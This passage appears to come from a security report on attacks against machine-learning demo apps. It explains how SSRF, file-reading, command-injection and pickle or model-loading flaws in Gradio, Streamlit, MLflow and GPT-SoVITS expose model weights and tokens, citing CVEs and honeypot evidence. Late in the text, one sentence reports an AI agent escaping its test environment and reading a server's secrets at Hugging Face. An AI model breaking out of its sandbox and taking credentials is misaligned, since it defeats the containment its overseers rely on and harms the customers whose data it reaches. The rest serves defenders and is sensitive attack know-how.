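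The attacker can now send GET requests through the demo to any port on that machine and read the replies. After trying some ports, the attacker finds the inference server. Such servers commonly provide a list of loaded models, which may reveal the name and version of a private model. They also commonly provide a page of monitoring metrics, which may show how many requests the server handles and how much memory it uses. This information helps in planning an attack, but it doesn't include the weights.

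The weights are easier to reach through the cloud account. If the attacker's Space points the proxy to the metadata service instead of localhost, the proxy will request pages from there. On machines that still run the older version of Amazon's metadata service, a plain GET request returns temporary credentials, according to Security Arsenal. If those credentials allow access to the storage that holds the weights, the attacker can download them from anywhere without going through the demo again. The newer version requires a PUT request to obtain a token and a header to send it back, and an attacker who controls only the address of a GET request can't make that PUT request or set that header.

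| Attacker's aim | Request normally needed | Does a GET-only, full-read flaw suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| List the loaded models | GET | Yes |
| Read the server's metrics | GET | Yes |
| Get credentials from Amazon's older metadata service | GET | Yes, if the flaw reaches its address |
| Get credentials from Amazon's newer metadata service | PUT, then GET with a token in a header | No |
| Run a model | POST | No |
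| Load, replace or remove a model | POST | No |

An attacker who can send POST requests directly to the inference server could do more than a visitor to the public page, who can only run the background remover. The requests would bypass any limits that the demo sets, such as a maximum image size, and could run other models on the server. If the server also accepts commands to load models, the attacker could replace the developer's model, and every visitor would then get the replacement's output.

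The table describes normal practice, which a given inference server may not follow. Some tools in this part of the system rely heavily on attackers being unable to reach them. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported a flaw in LMCache, which stores intermediate results for language-model servers. Anyone who could connect to one of its server processes from another machine could run code there without logging in, and no fix existed. An SSRF flaw in a demo could trigger the LMCache flaw only if the port accepts ordinary web requests. An attacker could use a GET-only SSRF flaw to take over any internal service that ran code in response to a single GET request.

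Passwords on these tools can also be weak. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports on a test by the security company Wiz of 3,074 internet-facing gateways running LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to commercial models and holds the keys to them. Of these gateways, 294 accepted the example administrator key. Wiz could not test gateways on internal networks, which may be better or worse. Even a weak key would help against the attack on the photo app, though, because an attacker who controls only the address of a request usually cannot attach a key to it.

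### The attacks on MLflow

The clearest evidence that attackers use SSRF against machine-learning tools comes from MLflow, an open-source platform on which teams record experiments and manage models. MLflow is not a demo framework, but like many demos it often runs on a cloud machine without a login. It can send webhooks, automatic messages to an address the user chooses, for example when someone registers a new version of a model. Its function for testing webhooks sends a trial message and shows the user the reply, which amounts to full-read SSRF if the address is internal.

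MLflow's developers had already tried to prevent this. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in versions before 3.9.0, in which MLflow sent webhooks to any address without checking it. Version 3.10.0 added protection against SSRF, according to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*. But MLflow checked only the address the user had entered, as MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) explains, and then looked up the hostname again and followed any redirects.

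An attacker could therefore enter an external address that passed the check and then redirected MLflow to an internal one. A domain name that resolved to a harmless machine during the check and to an internal machine a moment later would also work. Webhooks use POST, but HTTP clients commonly switch to GET when they follow an ordinary redirect, so the limit on methods may not have protected the metadata service.

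Version 3.15.0 moved the check to the moment of connection. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-64849*, MLflow now checks the IP address of the machine it has reached and repeats the check for every redirect. This stops both tricks, because neither a redirect nor a change in where the name points can alter the address after the check.

The first-hand evidence of attacks comes from the security company watchTowr, which runs honeypots, or decoy servers that record what attackers do. In Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026), watchTowr threat intelligence specialist Yordan Ganchev said attackers were using the flaw against MLflow on cloud machines and trying to extract credentials from well-known internal addresses. The flaw had been public since 2 August 2026, and the attacks began within hours of it receiving a CVE number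 on 17 August.

*MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026), from the Canadian government's Cyber Centre, confirms that on 19 August CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack. US federal agencies had until 2 September to deal with it.

Honeypots contain no real secrets, so watchTowr's evidence shows what attackers wanted and how quickly they acted, but not how much they stole. None of these accounts names a victim. The number of vulnerable servers is also uncertain. Early reports included every version before 3.15.0, but OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), as amended in November, lists 3.3.0 as the first affected version. The amended record also clarifies that the flaw does not bypass MLflow's login, so attackers need a valid account wherever an administrator has turned the login on. It is off by default.

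There is less evidence of attacks on Gradio. CISA had recorded a public demonstration of the malicious-Space flaw but no exploitation by 2 March 2026, according to MITRE's *Gradio has SSRF via Malicious `proxy_url` Injection in `gr.load()` Config Processing* (2026). That flaw is harder to exploit at scale because each victim must first load the attacker's Space. The `/queue/join` flaw in older versions is more like MLflow's because an attacker can scan for apps that accept files by URL and attack them without any action by a developer.

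## How file-reading flaws expose weights and credentials

A demo that runs a model itself must be able to read the model's weights, so an attacker who can make it return any file can download the weights without running code or breaking into a cloud account. XSS is a poor way to get them because the script runs in a visitor's browser, which receives only the model's outputs. SSRF works only if another machine supplies the weights or credentials for the storage that holds them.

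Many file-reading flaws are forms of path traversal, in which a request names a file outside the folder the app is meant to serve. In the photo app, that folder is Gradio's cache, and the visitor's browser requests the cut-out photo by its path. A path can include steps up to the parent folder, so unless the server checks where the whole path ends, a request that starts in the cache can reach any file the app has permission to read.

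Local file inclusion is a looser term that comes from languages such as PHP, in which a page can load another file while it runs. An attacker who chooses that file can sometimes get the server to execute it. In Gradio's case, the term just means that the server returns a local file of the attacker's choice. The security company Horizon3 tracks several Gradio CVEs as one weakness, *Gradio Arbitrary File Read Vulnerability*, and describes it as path traversal, local file inclusion or both. The difference matters mainly for the fix, because a filter that looks for steps up to a parent folder doesn't stop an attacker who can supply a complete path.

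The attacker normally has to know where a file is, according to the Gradio maintainers' advisory reproduced in Vulners' *GHSA-6QM2-WPXQ-7QH2*. Model weights are often easy to locate because model libraries keep their downloads in standard folders, and a Space with public source code often reveals which model it loads. Secrets are even easier to find because Linux presents each process's environment variables as a file in a fixed place, and on Spaces those variables include the developer's tokens.

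### Six ways to read a file through Gradio

The security company Corgea lists at least a dozen flaws in Gradio since 2021 that let someone read or copy files they shouldn't. Six of them allow this in different ways.

| Flaw | What went wrong | Affected versions | CVSS scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-51449 | The folder check overlooked subfolders | 4.0 to 4.10 | 7.5 and 8.6 (high) |
| CVE-2024-1561 | Callers could run an internal copying function | 3.47 to 4.12 | 7.5 (high) |
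| CVE-2024-1728 | The server trusted a file path sent by the browser | Before 4.19.2 | 7.5 and 8.1 (high) |
| CVE-2024-47868 | Text returned by a function became a served file | Before 5.0 | 5.3 and 6.3 (medium), 7.5 (high) |
| CVE-2026-28414 | A Python update changed the result of a path check | Before 6.7, on Windows with Python 3.13 or later | 7.5 (high) |
| CVE-2026-49119 | A file browser accepted paths outside its folder | Before 6.16.0 | 8.7 (high) |

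The `/file` route, which also had an SSRF flaw under the same number, CVE-2023-51449, was supposed to return only files from Gradio's temporary folder. Its check on file paths did not account for subfolders, and an attacker could create one by uploading a file. A path that started in the subfolder and then led out of it passed the check. Naveen Sunkavally of Horizon3 explains the error in *Exploiting File Read Vulnerabilities in Gradio to Steal Secrets*, a company post republished by Security Boulevard. The same attack had worked on versions before 3.33, and a rewrite of the code for version 4.0 made it possible again. Ordinary browsers simplify such paths before sending them, so the attacker needed a program that sends them unchanged.

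Horizon3 reported the next flaw, CVE-2024-1561, on the day Gradio's maintainers published their advisory for the first. Some Gradio components have functions on the server that the page needs to call, and an endpoint called `/component_server` exists for this purpose. The endpoint let the caller name any function belonging to a component, including ones meant only for Gradio's own use. One of these copies a file into the cache so that the app can serve it. An attack took two steps:

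1. The attacker asked the endpoint to run the copying function on a file elsewhere on the machine, such as one that holds weights.
2. The attacker downloaded the copy from the cache through the normal file route.

The repaired check on the file route couldn't stop this, because the copy was in the cache. The CVE record classifies the flaw as path traversal, but the attacker just gave the file's full path. The copy could also outlast the attack, since Gradio doesn't clear its cache by default.

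Gradio's developers merged a fix within a week, on 27 December 2023, and released it in version 4.13. The CVE record did not appear until April 2024. The last release of Gradio 3, 3.50.2, has the flaw, so developers who had put off the large move to version 4 had no fixed version 3 release to install. Some may not have known they needed one, because NVD's list of affected versions starts at 4.12.0, according to GCVE's *Arbitrary Local File Read via Component Method Invocation in gradio-app/gradio* (2024). A scanner that relied on that list would have missed the flaw in 3.50.2 and 4.10.

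CVE-2024-1728 involved the upload button. When a visitor uploads a file, the server tells the browser where it saved the file, and the browser sends that path back with the request to run the developer's function. An attacker could read other files on the machine by changing the path. According to OSV's *Gradio allows users to access arbitrary files* (2026), Gradio's maintainers knew of no attacks on users that exploited the flaw. OSV's rating works out to 8.1, which assumes that the attacker can also alter data and stop the service. Reading a file does neither by itself, although a password in the file might allow both, so the 7.5 that Corgea also lists describes the flaw better.

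### When the developer's own function returns the path

Post-processing, the step that prepares a function's result for the page, created a risk that depended on how the developer had built the app. Several output components accept a file path as text and serve whatever file is there. This lets a developer's function save a video and simply return its name, but if the text comes from a visitor, the visitor can choose which file the app serves.

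MITRE's *Several components’ post-process steps may allow arbitrary file leaks in Gradio* (2024) gives the example of a drop-down list connected to a download button. The developer fills the list with the few files that visitors should be able to download. Gradio enforced the list only in the web page, so someone who called the function directly could send the path of any file and download it. Audio, video and chatbot components had the same weakness, CVE-2024-47868.

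The photo app would have been safe from this flaw because its function returns a grid of pixels rather than text. GitHub scored the flaw 6.3, partly because only some apps are built in a vulnerable way. GitHub also rated the loss of confidential data as low, which is hard to reconcile with a flaw that can return any file the app can read.

### Two flaws from the same Python function

Python's standard function for joining a folder and a path drops the folder if the path is absolute, meaning that it starts from the root of the disk. A developer who uses the function to confine visitors to a folder therefore has to reject absolute paths first.

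Gradio's FileExplorer component, which shows visitors the contents of a folder, did not reject paths that led outside that folder. Before version 6.16.0, an absolute path made Python discard the folder, and a path could also step up to a parent folder, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2179* (2026). The flaw became public in July 2026, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54771* (2026) lists it as CVE-2026-49119. Apps without this component don't have the flaw.

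CVE-2026-28414 was harder to foresee, because here Gradio did check for absolute paths, but relied on Python to recognise them. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-64* (2026), Python 3.13 no longer counts Windows paths as absolute if they start with a slash but name no drive. These paths therefore passed Gradio's check, but Python still dropped the folder when joining the two. A developer could expose an app to the flaw just by upgrading Python. Python 3.13 came out in October 2024 and Gradio's maintainers disclosed the flaw in February 2026, so it may have gone unnoticed for up to sixteen months.

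Setting a password on the app did not protect it, because attackers could exploit the flaw without logging in. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22409* (2026) credits the flaw's discovery to nvn1729, which is also the account name on Horizon3's test Space from 2023.

Gradio lets developers list files that the app must never serve. GitLab's *CVE-2024-12217* (2025) describes another Windows flaw, in which an alternative way of writing a file's path bypassed this list. A rule that compares text can fail whenever the operating system accepts more than one way of writing the same path.

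### Streamlit's custom components and static files

Streamlit developers can add custom components, which are extra widgets with their own web files. In versions 0.63.0 to 1.11.0, an attacker could put a path into the URL for those files and make the server return other files from its disk. Only apps that used custom components were vulnerable. GitLab's *CVE-2022-35918* (2022) lists server logs and any file readable by all users of the machine as data that could leak. Weight files are often readable by all users.

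The flaw's official severity score is 6.5 (medium), while most comparable Gradio flaws score 7.5. The lower score is based on the assumption that a user must take part in the attack, but the attacker can send the address to the server directly. Without that assumption, the score would also be 7.5. The advisory also mentions overwriting files, but the score includes no damage to data, so either the advisory or the score is wrong.

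Version 1.11.1 partly fixed the flaw in the summer of 2022. GitLab's *GMS-2024-20* (2024) reports that some files could still leak under specific conditions until version 1.30.0, which Streamlit's maintainers announced as the full fix in January 2024. Developers who had upgraded promptly were partly exposed for another 17 months. The notice calls the remaining problem minor and rates it 5.3 because an attack would be difficult.

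CVE-2024-42474 affected Streamlit on Windows if the developer had turned on static file sharing, a feature for serving images and other fixed files. Snowflake learned of the flaw through its bug bounty programme on 12 May 2024 and patched it on 25 July in version 1.37.0, according to GitLab's *CVE-2024-42474* (2024). The stated damage is theft of the Windows user's password hash, a value calculated from the password, rather than theft of files. The flaw resembles CVE-2026-33682, a later Streamlit flaw on Windows. Neither flaw returns the weights, but an attacker who recovers the password may be able to log in to the machine that holds them.

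### Horizon3's test on Spaces

Horizon3 tested what an attacker could gain from the Gradio flaws on Hugging Face's own platform. In December 2023, Sunkavally set up a Space running Gradio 4.10, gave it a made-up secret, and used the flaws to read the secret back. The reply also contained the container's other environment variables. Horizon3 included the demonstration in its report to Hugging Face, and Gradio's developers fixed both flaws before the end of the month.

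On 2 June 2024, more than five months later, Sunkavally restarted the test Space. It was still running Gradio 4.10, and both attacks still worked. A settings file in each Space fixes the Gradio version, normally the one current when the developer published the app, and only the developer can change it. According to Security Boulevard, a substantial portion of the other Spaces that Horizon3 looked at were also out of date. Horizon3 did not publish a count or attack other people's Spaces, so the number that would have leaked secrets is unknown. It would include only apps that were out of date, running and reachable, and that contained a secret.

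Hugging Face responded within a week. It emailed the owners of outdated Spaces, added a warning to the site and configured its web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach an app, to block attacks on six of the known CVEs. Horizon3 helped test the firewall but expected attackers to find ways around it eventually. The firewall also protects only Spaces, so old copies of Gradio on a company's server, or on a laptop with a share link, remained vulnerable.

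### The secrets incident of May 2024

Horizon3 restarted its test Space because Hugging Face announced on 31 May 2024 that it had detected unauthorised access to its Spaces platform earlier that week. In its *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024), Hugging Face said the access related specifically to Spaces' secrets and that it suspected someone had obtained some of them. The company revoked some of the tokens among those secrets, emailed their owners and reported the incident to law enforcement and data protection authorities. It did not say how many Spaces or users were involved.

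Hugging Face also did not say how the intruder got in, and no public account establishes the cause. The Gradio flaws could have been the route, since they expose exactly this kind of secret and still worked on Spaces that week, but Horizon3 itself wrote that it had "no idea" whether anyone had used them. After the incident, Hugging Face removed tokens that belonged to whole organisations and began to protect secrets with a key management service. These changes suggest concern about how the platform itself stored secrets, but a company might make them after any theft of secrets. A later review by BTW Media still treats the original statement as the main public evidence.

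The two events do have a practical connection. After the incident, Hugging Face advised users to replace their keys and tokens. A developer who did this but kept an old version of Gradio would have put the new secrets in the same place as the old ones, where an attacker could have read them the same way.

### A simulated login that gave away a real token

A token can also leak without any file reading. Gradio simulates Hugging Face sign-in so that developers can try out their apps outside Spaces. In CVE-2026-27167, the simulation signed visitors in as the owner of the machine, which put the owner's real token in the visitors' session cookies.

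According to GCVE's *GHSA-H3H8-3V2V-RG7M* (2026), the attack requires a saved token on the machine and an app that uses the simulated sign-in and that the attacker can reach. Saved tokens are common among people who download private models. The app must also lack the secret that identifies it to Hugging Face's real login service, which is normally absent outside Spaces. The flaw was present for about two years, in versions from 4.16.0 up to 6.6.0.

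The advisory's title also mentions a "hardcoded session secret", meaning that every such app signed its cookies with the same value, which anyone could find in Gradio's source code. This was a mistake, but the visitor could have read the token even if the secret had been random, because a signature lets the server detect changes to a cookie but does not hide its contents.

Ratings of the flaw's severity vary widely. Tenable's *Mocked OAuth Login Exposes Server Credentials and Uses Hardcoded Session Secret* rates it "high". The GitHub advisory that GCVE copies rates it "low", and its CVSS metrics give a score of 0 because they include no loss of confidential data. Yet the same advisory describes how a stranger can obtain the owner's token. Changing the confidentiality metric to "high" raises the score to 5.9, the other score Corgea lists. Even 5.9 doesn't account for what the thief can then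 do on Hugging Face. A company that decides what to patch by score alone could have skipped this flaw.

### Copying the weights or stealing the token

An attacker can use one of these flaws to copy a private model's weights from the demo, or to steal a Hugging Face token and download the weights with it. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is 14 GB, which takes about 19 minutes to copy at 100 megabits per second. The token is a few dozen characters long and fits into a single short reply.

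Model size greatly affects the first method. The times below assume that the connection runs at full speed throughout and that nobody else is using it.

| Model | Size of weights | At 20 Mbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image model | 200 MB | 80 seconds | 16 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 93 minutes | 19 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 70 billion parameters | 140 GB | 15.6 hours | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes |

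The slowest column applies to many share links, because the weights have to be uploaded over the developer's own internet connection, and home connections often have slow upload speeds. Downloading a large model might also slow the demo noticeably, and if the connection keeps breaking, the 72-hour link might expire before the download finishes. With CVE-2024-1561, the machine also needed enough free disk space for a second copy of the file. These obstacles don't protect a small model like the photo app's background remover, whose weights an attacker could take in the time it takes to process a few pictures.

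With a stolen token, an attacker downloads the 14 GB of weights from Hugging Face's servers instead of through the demo, so the demo's owner sees no unusual traffic. The attacker can also use the token to download the next version of the model, and a token with broad read rights gives access to every private model in the account. Revoking the token stops further downloads but doesn't recover weights the attacker has already copied.

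Which method works depends on where the developer keeps things:

| Where the weights and tokens are | Can the attacker copy the weights from the demo? | Can the attacker download them with a stolen token? |
|---|---|---|
| Private weights in the demo's container, with the token that fetched them | Yes | Yes |
| Private weights built into the container, no token | Yes | No |
| Private weights on an inference server, and the demo holds a token that can read the model's files | No | Yes |
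| Private weights on an inference server, and the demo holds only a key for running the model | No | No |
| Public weights | Nothing to steal | Nothing to steal, but the token may open other private models |

The setup in the first row is a natural way to build a private demo on Spaces. When the app starts, it fetches the model using a token from its environment variables. The same process can then read both the weights and the token, so one file-reading flaw exposes both.

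Narrowing a token's rights protects the owner's other models, but it protects the demo's own model only if the token can't download it, as in the fourth row. If the demo uses the token to download its model, anyone who steals the token can download the model too. Even when the token can't download the model, an attacker may be able to use the stolen token to run it at the owner's expense.

### Whether anyone has stolen weights this way

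There is no public record of anyone stealing weights through a Gradio or Streamlit app, but there is evidence that people have tried to read files. According to GCVE, the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that runs honeypots, saw attempts to exploit CVE-2024-1561 between September 2024 and August 2026. The numbers are small, with ten connections on the last day recorded. The attempts could have been aimed at models, tokens or anything else on the disk. In an October 2025 entry in the same record, KEVIntel, a service that tracks exploited flaws, claims successful exploitation but names no victim and gives no details.

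The best-documented theft of credentials by file reading happened at Hugging Face in July 2026, through dataset processing rather than a demo. An AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment and used a flaw in that processing to read local files, including the server's secrets and tokens. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agent reached five customer datasets, and no other customer-facing models, datasets or Spaces were affected. This incident, which is separate from the one in 2024, shows that an intruder who can read a server's files may go for the environment variables first, even when many models are stored nearby.

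The lack of recorded thefts is weaker evidence that none happened than a lack of recorded defacements or crashes would be, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the model keeps working. To detect a theft, the owner would have to notice an unusually large download in the traffic or unfamiliar use of a token in the account's history, and many people who put up a demo for a week never check either.

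## Code injection: when a user's input runs on the server

An attacker who can run code on the server can not only read files but also change them, start programs and send requests, with all the permissions the demo has. Advisories call this remote code execution (RCE), and several kinds of mistake lead to it.

Code injection is the most direct of the three vulnerabilities. Suppose the photo app asks visitors to type the corner coordinates of the area they want to keep, and the developer turns that text into numbers with Python's `eval` function. `eval` runs any Python expression, so a visitor could enter one that reads the developer's secrets. Command injection is the same mistake with a shell, the program that runs typed commands.

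In unsafe deserialization, the attack comes through a saved object instead of typed text. Serializing an object turns it into bytes for storage, and deserializing rebuilds the object from those bytes. Some formats let the bytes name functions for the program to call while it rebuilds the object, so whoever wrote the file can choose what runs when someone loads it.

| Flaw | What the attacker supplies | What the server does with it |
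|---|---|---|
| Code injection | Text | Runs it in a language such as Python |
| Command injection | Text | Runs it as a shell command |
| Unsafe deserialization | A saved object | Calls the functions it names while rebuilding it |
| Path traversal | A file path | Reads or writes a file outside the intended folder |
| Prompt injection | Instructions to a model | Feeds them to the model, whose output changes |

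Neither path traversal nor prompt injection runs code by itself. With path traversal, an attacker who can write files may be able to replace one that the server runs later. With prompt injection, an attacker can get a model to write a shell command, but the command is only text and does no harm on the server until the app passes it to a shell. Gu and colleagues left prompt injection out of their survey of public demos because it targets the model rather than the system around it.

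### From a text box to a shell command

In the most common injection flaw that Gu and colleagues found, a demo inserts a visitor's text directly into a shell command or passes it to `eval`. This usually happens where the app prepares a file for the model with an outside tool such as ffmpeg, which converts video and audio.

Suppose the photo app's developer adds a video mode. The visitor uploads a clip and types the second at which it should start, and the app calls ffmpeg to trim the clip. The developer could write that call in either of two ways:

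```python
# Unsafe: a shell reads the whole line
subprocess.run(f"ffmpeg -i {clip} -ss {start} {result}", shell=True)

# Safer: ffmpeg receives each item separately
subprocess.run(["ffmpeg", "-i", clip, "-ss", start, result])
```

Researchers look for such flaws by tracing data from a source, where a visitor's input enters the program, to a sink, where it can do damage. In the unsafe version, the start time travels like this:

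1. The visitor types it into a Gradio text box, which is the source.
2. Gradio passes the text to the developer's function unchanged.
3. The function pastes the text into the ffmpeg command.
4. `subprocess.run`, the sink, hands the whole line to a shell because the developer set `shell=True`.
5. The shell splits the line into commands. Certain characters mean that one command has ended and another begins, and they have that meaning whether the developer or the visitor typed them.
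6. If the visitor's text contained such a character followed by a command, the shell runs that command too.

The safer version starts ffmpeg directly from Python, without a shell, and passes it a list of arguments. The visitor's whole text is a single argument, which ffmpeg reads as the start time. If it isn't a valid time, ffmpeg reports an error.

Some values can still do harm in an argument list, because ffmpeg interprets what it receives. It may treat text that starts with a hyphen as an option. If the text box were for the input file instead of the start time, a visitor could enter a web address and ffmpeg would fetch it, which is SSRF. The developer can prevent such problems with the start time by accepting only a positive number.

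A tool that the app runs may also have a flaw of its own. The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate Ghostscript Sandbox-Escape RCE via Crafted File Uploads in Popular Apps* (2026) reports one in Ghostscript, which many apps use to process PDF and PostScript files. A specially made file could escape Ghostscript's restrictions on documents and run commands on the server. Calling Ghostscript with a safe argument list would not have prevented this, because the app would still have passed it the file.

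Automated searches miss some of these paths and flag others that are safe. Gu and colleagues' tool traced text from Gradio's `Textbox` and Streamlit's `text_input` and `text_area` to sinks such as `os.system`, `eval` and `subprocess`, and flagged 1,442 possible injection points. Some flagged apps were safe because they checked the text along the way. One passed the text to `os.system` only after confirming that it named a valid file.

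The tool's list of sources did not include drop-down menus. Gradio once enforced menu choices only in the web page, even if the developer had set the menu to refuse custom values, according to GitLab's *GHSA-26jh-r8g2-6fpr* (2024). Code that inserted a menu choice into a shell command could therefore have had the same flaw as code that used a text box.

The Gradio interface of GPT-SoVITS, an open-source voice-cloning program, has boxes where users enter the paths of the folders that hold their recordings. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-49835*, the function that starts speech recognition inserted this text into a command and ran it. The flaw affected releases up to 20250228v3, and no fixed version was known when the record appeared.

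In July 2026, a new record, OSV's *CVE-2026-63766*, listed speech recognition, audio slicing, noise removal and vocal separation as functions that put text-box values into commands with `shell=True`. The vulnerability scores 9.3 ("critical") because an attacker needs no account and no help from a user. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-63766* (2026) lists every release up to 20250606v2pro as affected, so the problem was still present in the June 2025 version.

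### What the attacker gains

Commands injected into a demo run under the demo's user account. The attacker can print the environment variables and any secrets in them. One vulnerable app that Gu and colleagues examined held OpenAI and Anthropic keys and a Hugging Face token. The attacker can also copy any weights that the demo loads, or use its GPU for other work.

Code injection lets an attacker collect data from future visitors, which a file-reading flaw allows only if the attacker keeps coming back. Because visitors can share a container, an attacker can change the running app so that it copies every later upload. None of the three hosting platforms that Gu and colleagues studied deleted temporary files between sessions. All three also let apps connect to outside machines over the standard web ports, so the changed app can send the copies to the attacker.

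Code injection also removes the limits of a GET-only SSRF flaw. If the demo's machine can reach the inference server or Amazon's newer metadata service, the attacker can send it any kind of request, using any key the demo holds.

On a hosting service, the container limits the damage. Gu and colleagues looked for known ways to get from one app to another on the three platforms and found none. Restarting the app from a clean image normally removes the attacker's changes, but stolen tokens keep working until the owner revokes them. A demo on a developer's laptop usually runs without a container, so injected commands can read and change everything the developer's account can, including work unrelated to the model.

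### How loading a model can run code

Many model files contain more than numerical weights. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, saves models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and an instruction can call a function. An attacker can write a file that calls a function to start a program when the file is loaded, before the model has processed any input.

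A developer who loads a file is trusting whoever made it, and a demo becomes vulnerable when it lets visitors choose the file. In 2025, GitHub Security Lab described five such flaws in GPT-SoVITS. The user picks a model in the web interface, which sends the model's path to the server, and the server passes that path to `torch.load`, PyTorch's loading function.

An attacker also needs a malicious file at a known path on the server. If the app accepts uploads, the attacker may be able to upload one by passing it off as audio or an image.

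PyTorch's restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, rebuilds only arrays of numbers and a few simple types, and has been the default since version 2.6. Four of the five flaws involve calls that don't set `weights_only`, so version 2.6 or later would have blocked ordinary pickle attacks on them. In the fifth, the call sets `weights_only=False`, which turns the restriction off in any version.

GitHub Security Lab first asked the project for a security contact on 14 March 2025 and asked again in May, but its timeline records no reply. In June, the lab requested CVE numbers under its policy of disclosing flaws after 90 days. OSV's entry for one of the five flaws, *CVE-2025-49840* (2025), listed no fixed version when it was published in July.

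### The GPT-SoVITS model endpoint

A similar flaw became public on 30 November 2026. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-140281* (2026), an attacker without an account can exploit unsafe deserialization through GPT-SoVITS's `/set_model` endpoint, which changes the model the program uses.

This endpoint most likely belongs to a separate API for other programs, not to the Gradio interface. OffSeq calls it an "API endpoint" and mentions no Gradio component, whereas the 2025 reports name the menus and the functions behind them. That phrase alone is not conclusive, because Gradio also gives functions addresses that programs can call. But Gradio groups those addresses under their own path, so a bare `/set_model` looks like a route the project's developers wrote themselves. The record does not name the source file, which would be needed to confirm this.

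A Gradio share link forwards traffic only to the Gradio app, so it would not expose an API on another port. A password on the Gradio page would not protect that API. If the API runs next to a public demo and accepts GET requests, an attacker might reach it through an SSRF flaw in the demo, but would still need a malicious model file that the API can open.

The flaw scores 9.2 ("critical") under CVSS 4.0 and 8.1 ("high") under CVSS 3.1. The attack counts as complex in both scores, perhaps partly because the attacker must place a file first. This complexity hardly lowers the CVSS 4.0 score, since the command-injection flaw in the same program, which is easy to exploit, scores only 0.1 higher.

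OffSeq found no attacks or public exploit code on the day of publication, but that is too early to mean much. The record lists the affected range as "through version 0", so users can't tell from it whether a particular release is safe.

### Formats and hubs presented as secure

Some libraries avoid pickle and describe a model in JSON, a plain text format for data. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested two libraries that present this as a security feature: Keras, which is used to build neural networks, and Skops, which Hugging Face introduced for sharing models made with scikit-learn. They found six flaws that let a model file run code when somebody loaded it.

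These JSON files list the classes and functions that the library should use to rebuild the model, so loading one can run code even though JSON itself can't run. In Keras, a file could list Python's function for starting programs as a layer of the network, and Keras would call it during loading. The attack worked even when `safe_mode`, a setting meant to block embedded code, was on.

Keras 3.9 restricted loading to a list of trusted modules, mostly its own. The researchers then made a file that used Keras's own functions to turn safe mode off. A third flaw was easier to exploit, because Keras ignored safe mode without warning when it loaded files in an older format. Version 3.11.3 fixed this.

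Two of the Skops flaws arose because Skops showed the user one part of an entry for approval, then acted on another part when loading. The third was in its tool for writing model descriptions, which switched without warning to a pickle-based loader if a file was not in the expected format. Skops's maintainers fixed all three.

Hugging Face also scans uploaded models, so the researchers tested the scanners by uploading their files, with the company's permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. The site labelled two of the malicious Skops files "Safe" because none of its four scanners supported the format. It labelled two harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a kind of layer that can hold code. The scanners may have improved since, but whatever their detection rate, a "Safe" label is misleading if it also covers files they can't check.

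Such labels make people more comfortable loading models. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Their average comfort with loading a shared Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when the code had `safe_mode` on, and the number worried about the model running code fell from 44 to 8. The sample is small and came partly from the researchers' own contacts, but the change is large. Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer treats `safe_mode` as a security boundary, and that "models are code".

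Model formats that can express less are safer. ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, allows only a fixed set of operations unless the user adds more. PyTorch's restricted mode loads only the weights, so the developer has to separately supply the code that defines the model.

A model's custom code often comes from the same unknown uploader as its weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library can download Python files with a model and run them if the developer sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face model repositories, or 1.74%. The code runs with all the permissions of the process that loads the model, and in a demo that process usually also serves the page.

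Siddiq and colleagues also scanned this code for weaknesses. One scanner flagged 7.7% of the repositories with custom code, mostly for a harmless habit in handling errors. Another flagged 4.6%, and about two-thirds of the weaknesses it found were unsafe deserialization. These findings are signs of careless code rather than attacks. A demo is in greater danger if an attacker takes over a trusted author's account and changes the files, because the demo may download the new version the next time it starts.

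CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reports that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 of the library saved one kind of custom file before checking whether the developer had agreed to run remote code. The library still did not run the file without consent, so an attacker could use the flaw to put code on the machine but needed another way to run it.

### Disputed cases

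A trust boundary separates people or programs that have different rights. An attack crosses it when someone with fewer rights gets a system to do something reserved for someone with more. In the video example, a stranger who is only allowed to submit a clip can run commands with the developer's rights. In some reports of code injection, it is harder to tell whether the attack crosses a trust boundary.

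CVE-2024-39236 concerns a function that Gradio uses when a developer generates `.pyi` files, which tell code editors what types of data a program expects. Wiz's *CVE-2024-39236* explains that the function passes its input to a template engine without proper checks, and the engine can run code in that input. This is code injection, but the input comes from the developer's own Python code, not from a visitor to a demo. The developer can already run any Python they like, so the attack gives them no new access.

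GitHub withdrew its advisory on the grounds that the flaw only affects someone who runs specially written code that happens to use Gradio. GitLab's *CVE-2024-39236* (2024) reproduces this explanation. The CVE remains published. MITRE's *CVE-2024-39236* (2024) marks it as disputed and includes Gradio's objection that the user is "attacking himself", but still shows a score of 9.8, which is based on a stranger attacking over the network.

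The score still affects other work. Gu and colleagues counted apps running outdated versions of Gradio as exposed to remote code execution if they had any of five flaws. The five include CVE-2024-39236 and CVE-2024-1728, the upload-button flaw that let attackers read files, but neither directly lets a visitor run code on a demo.

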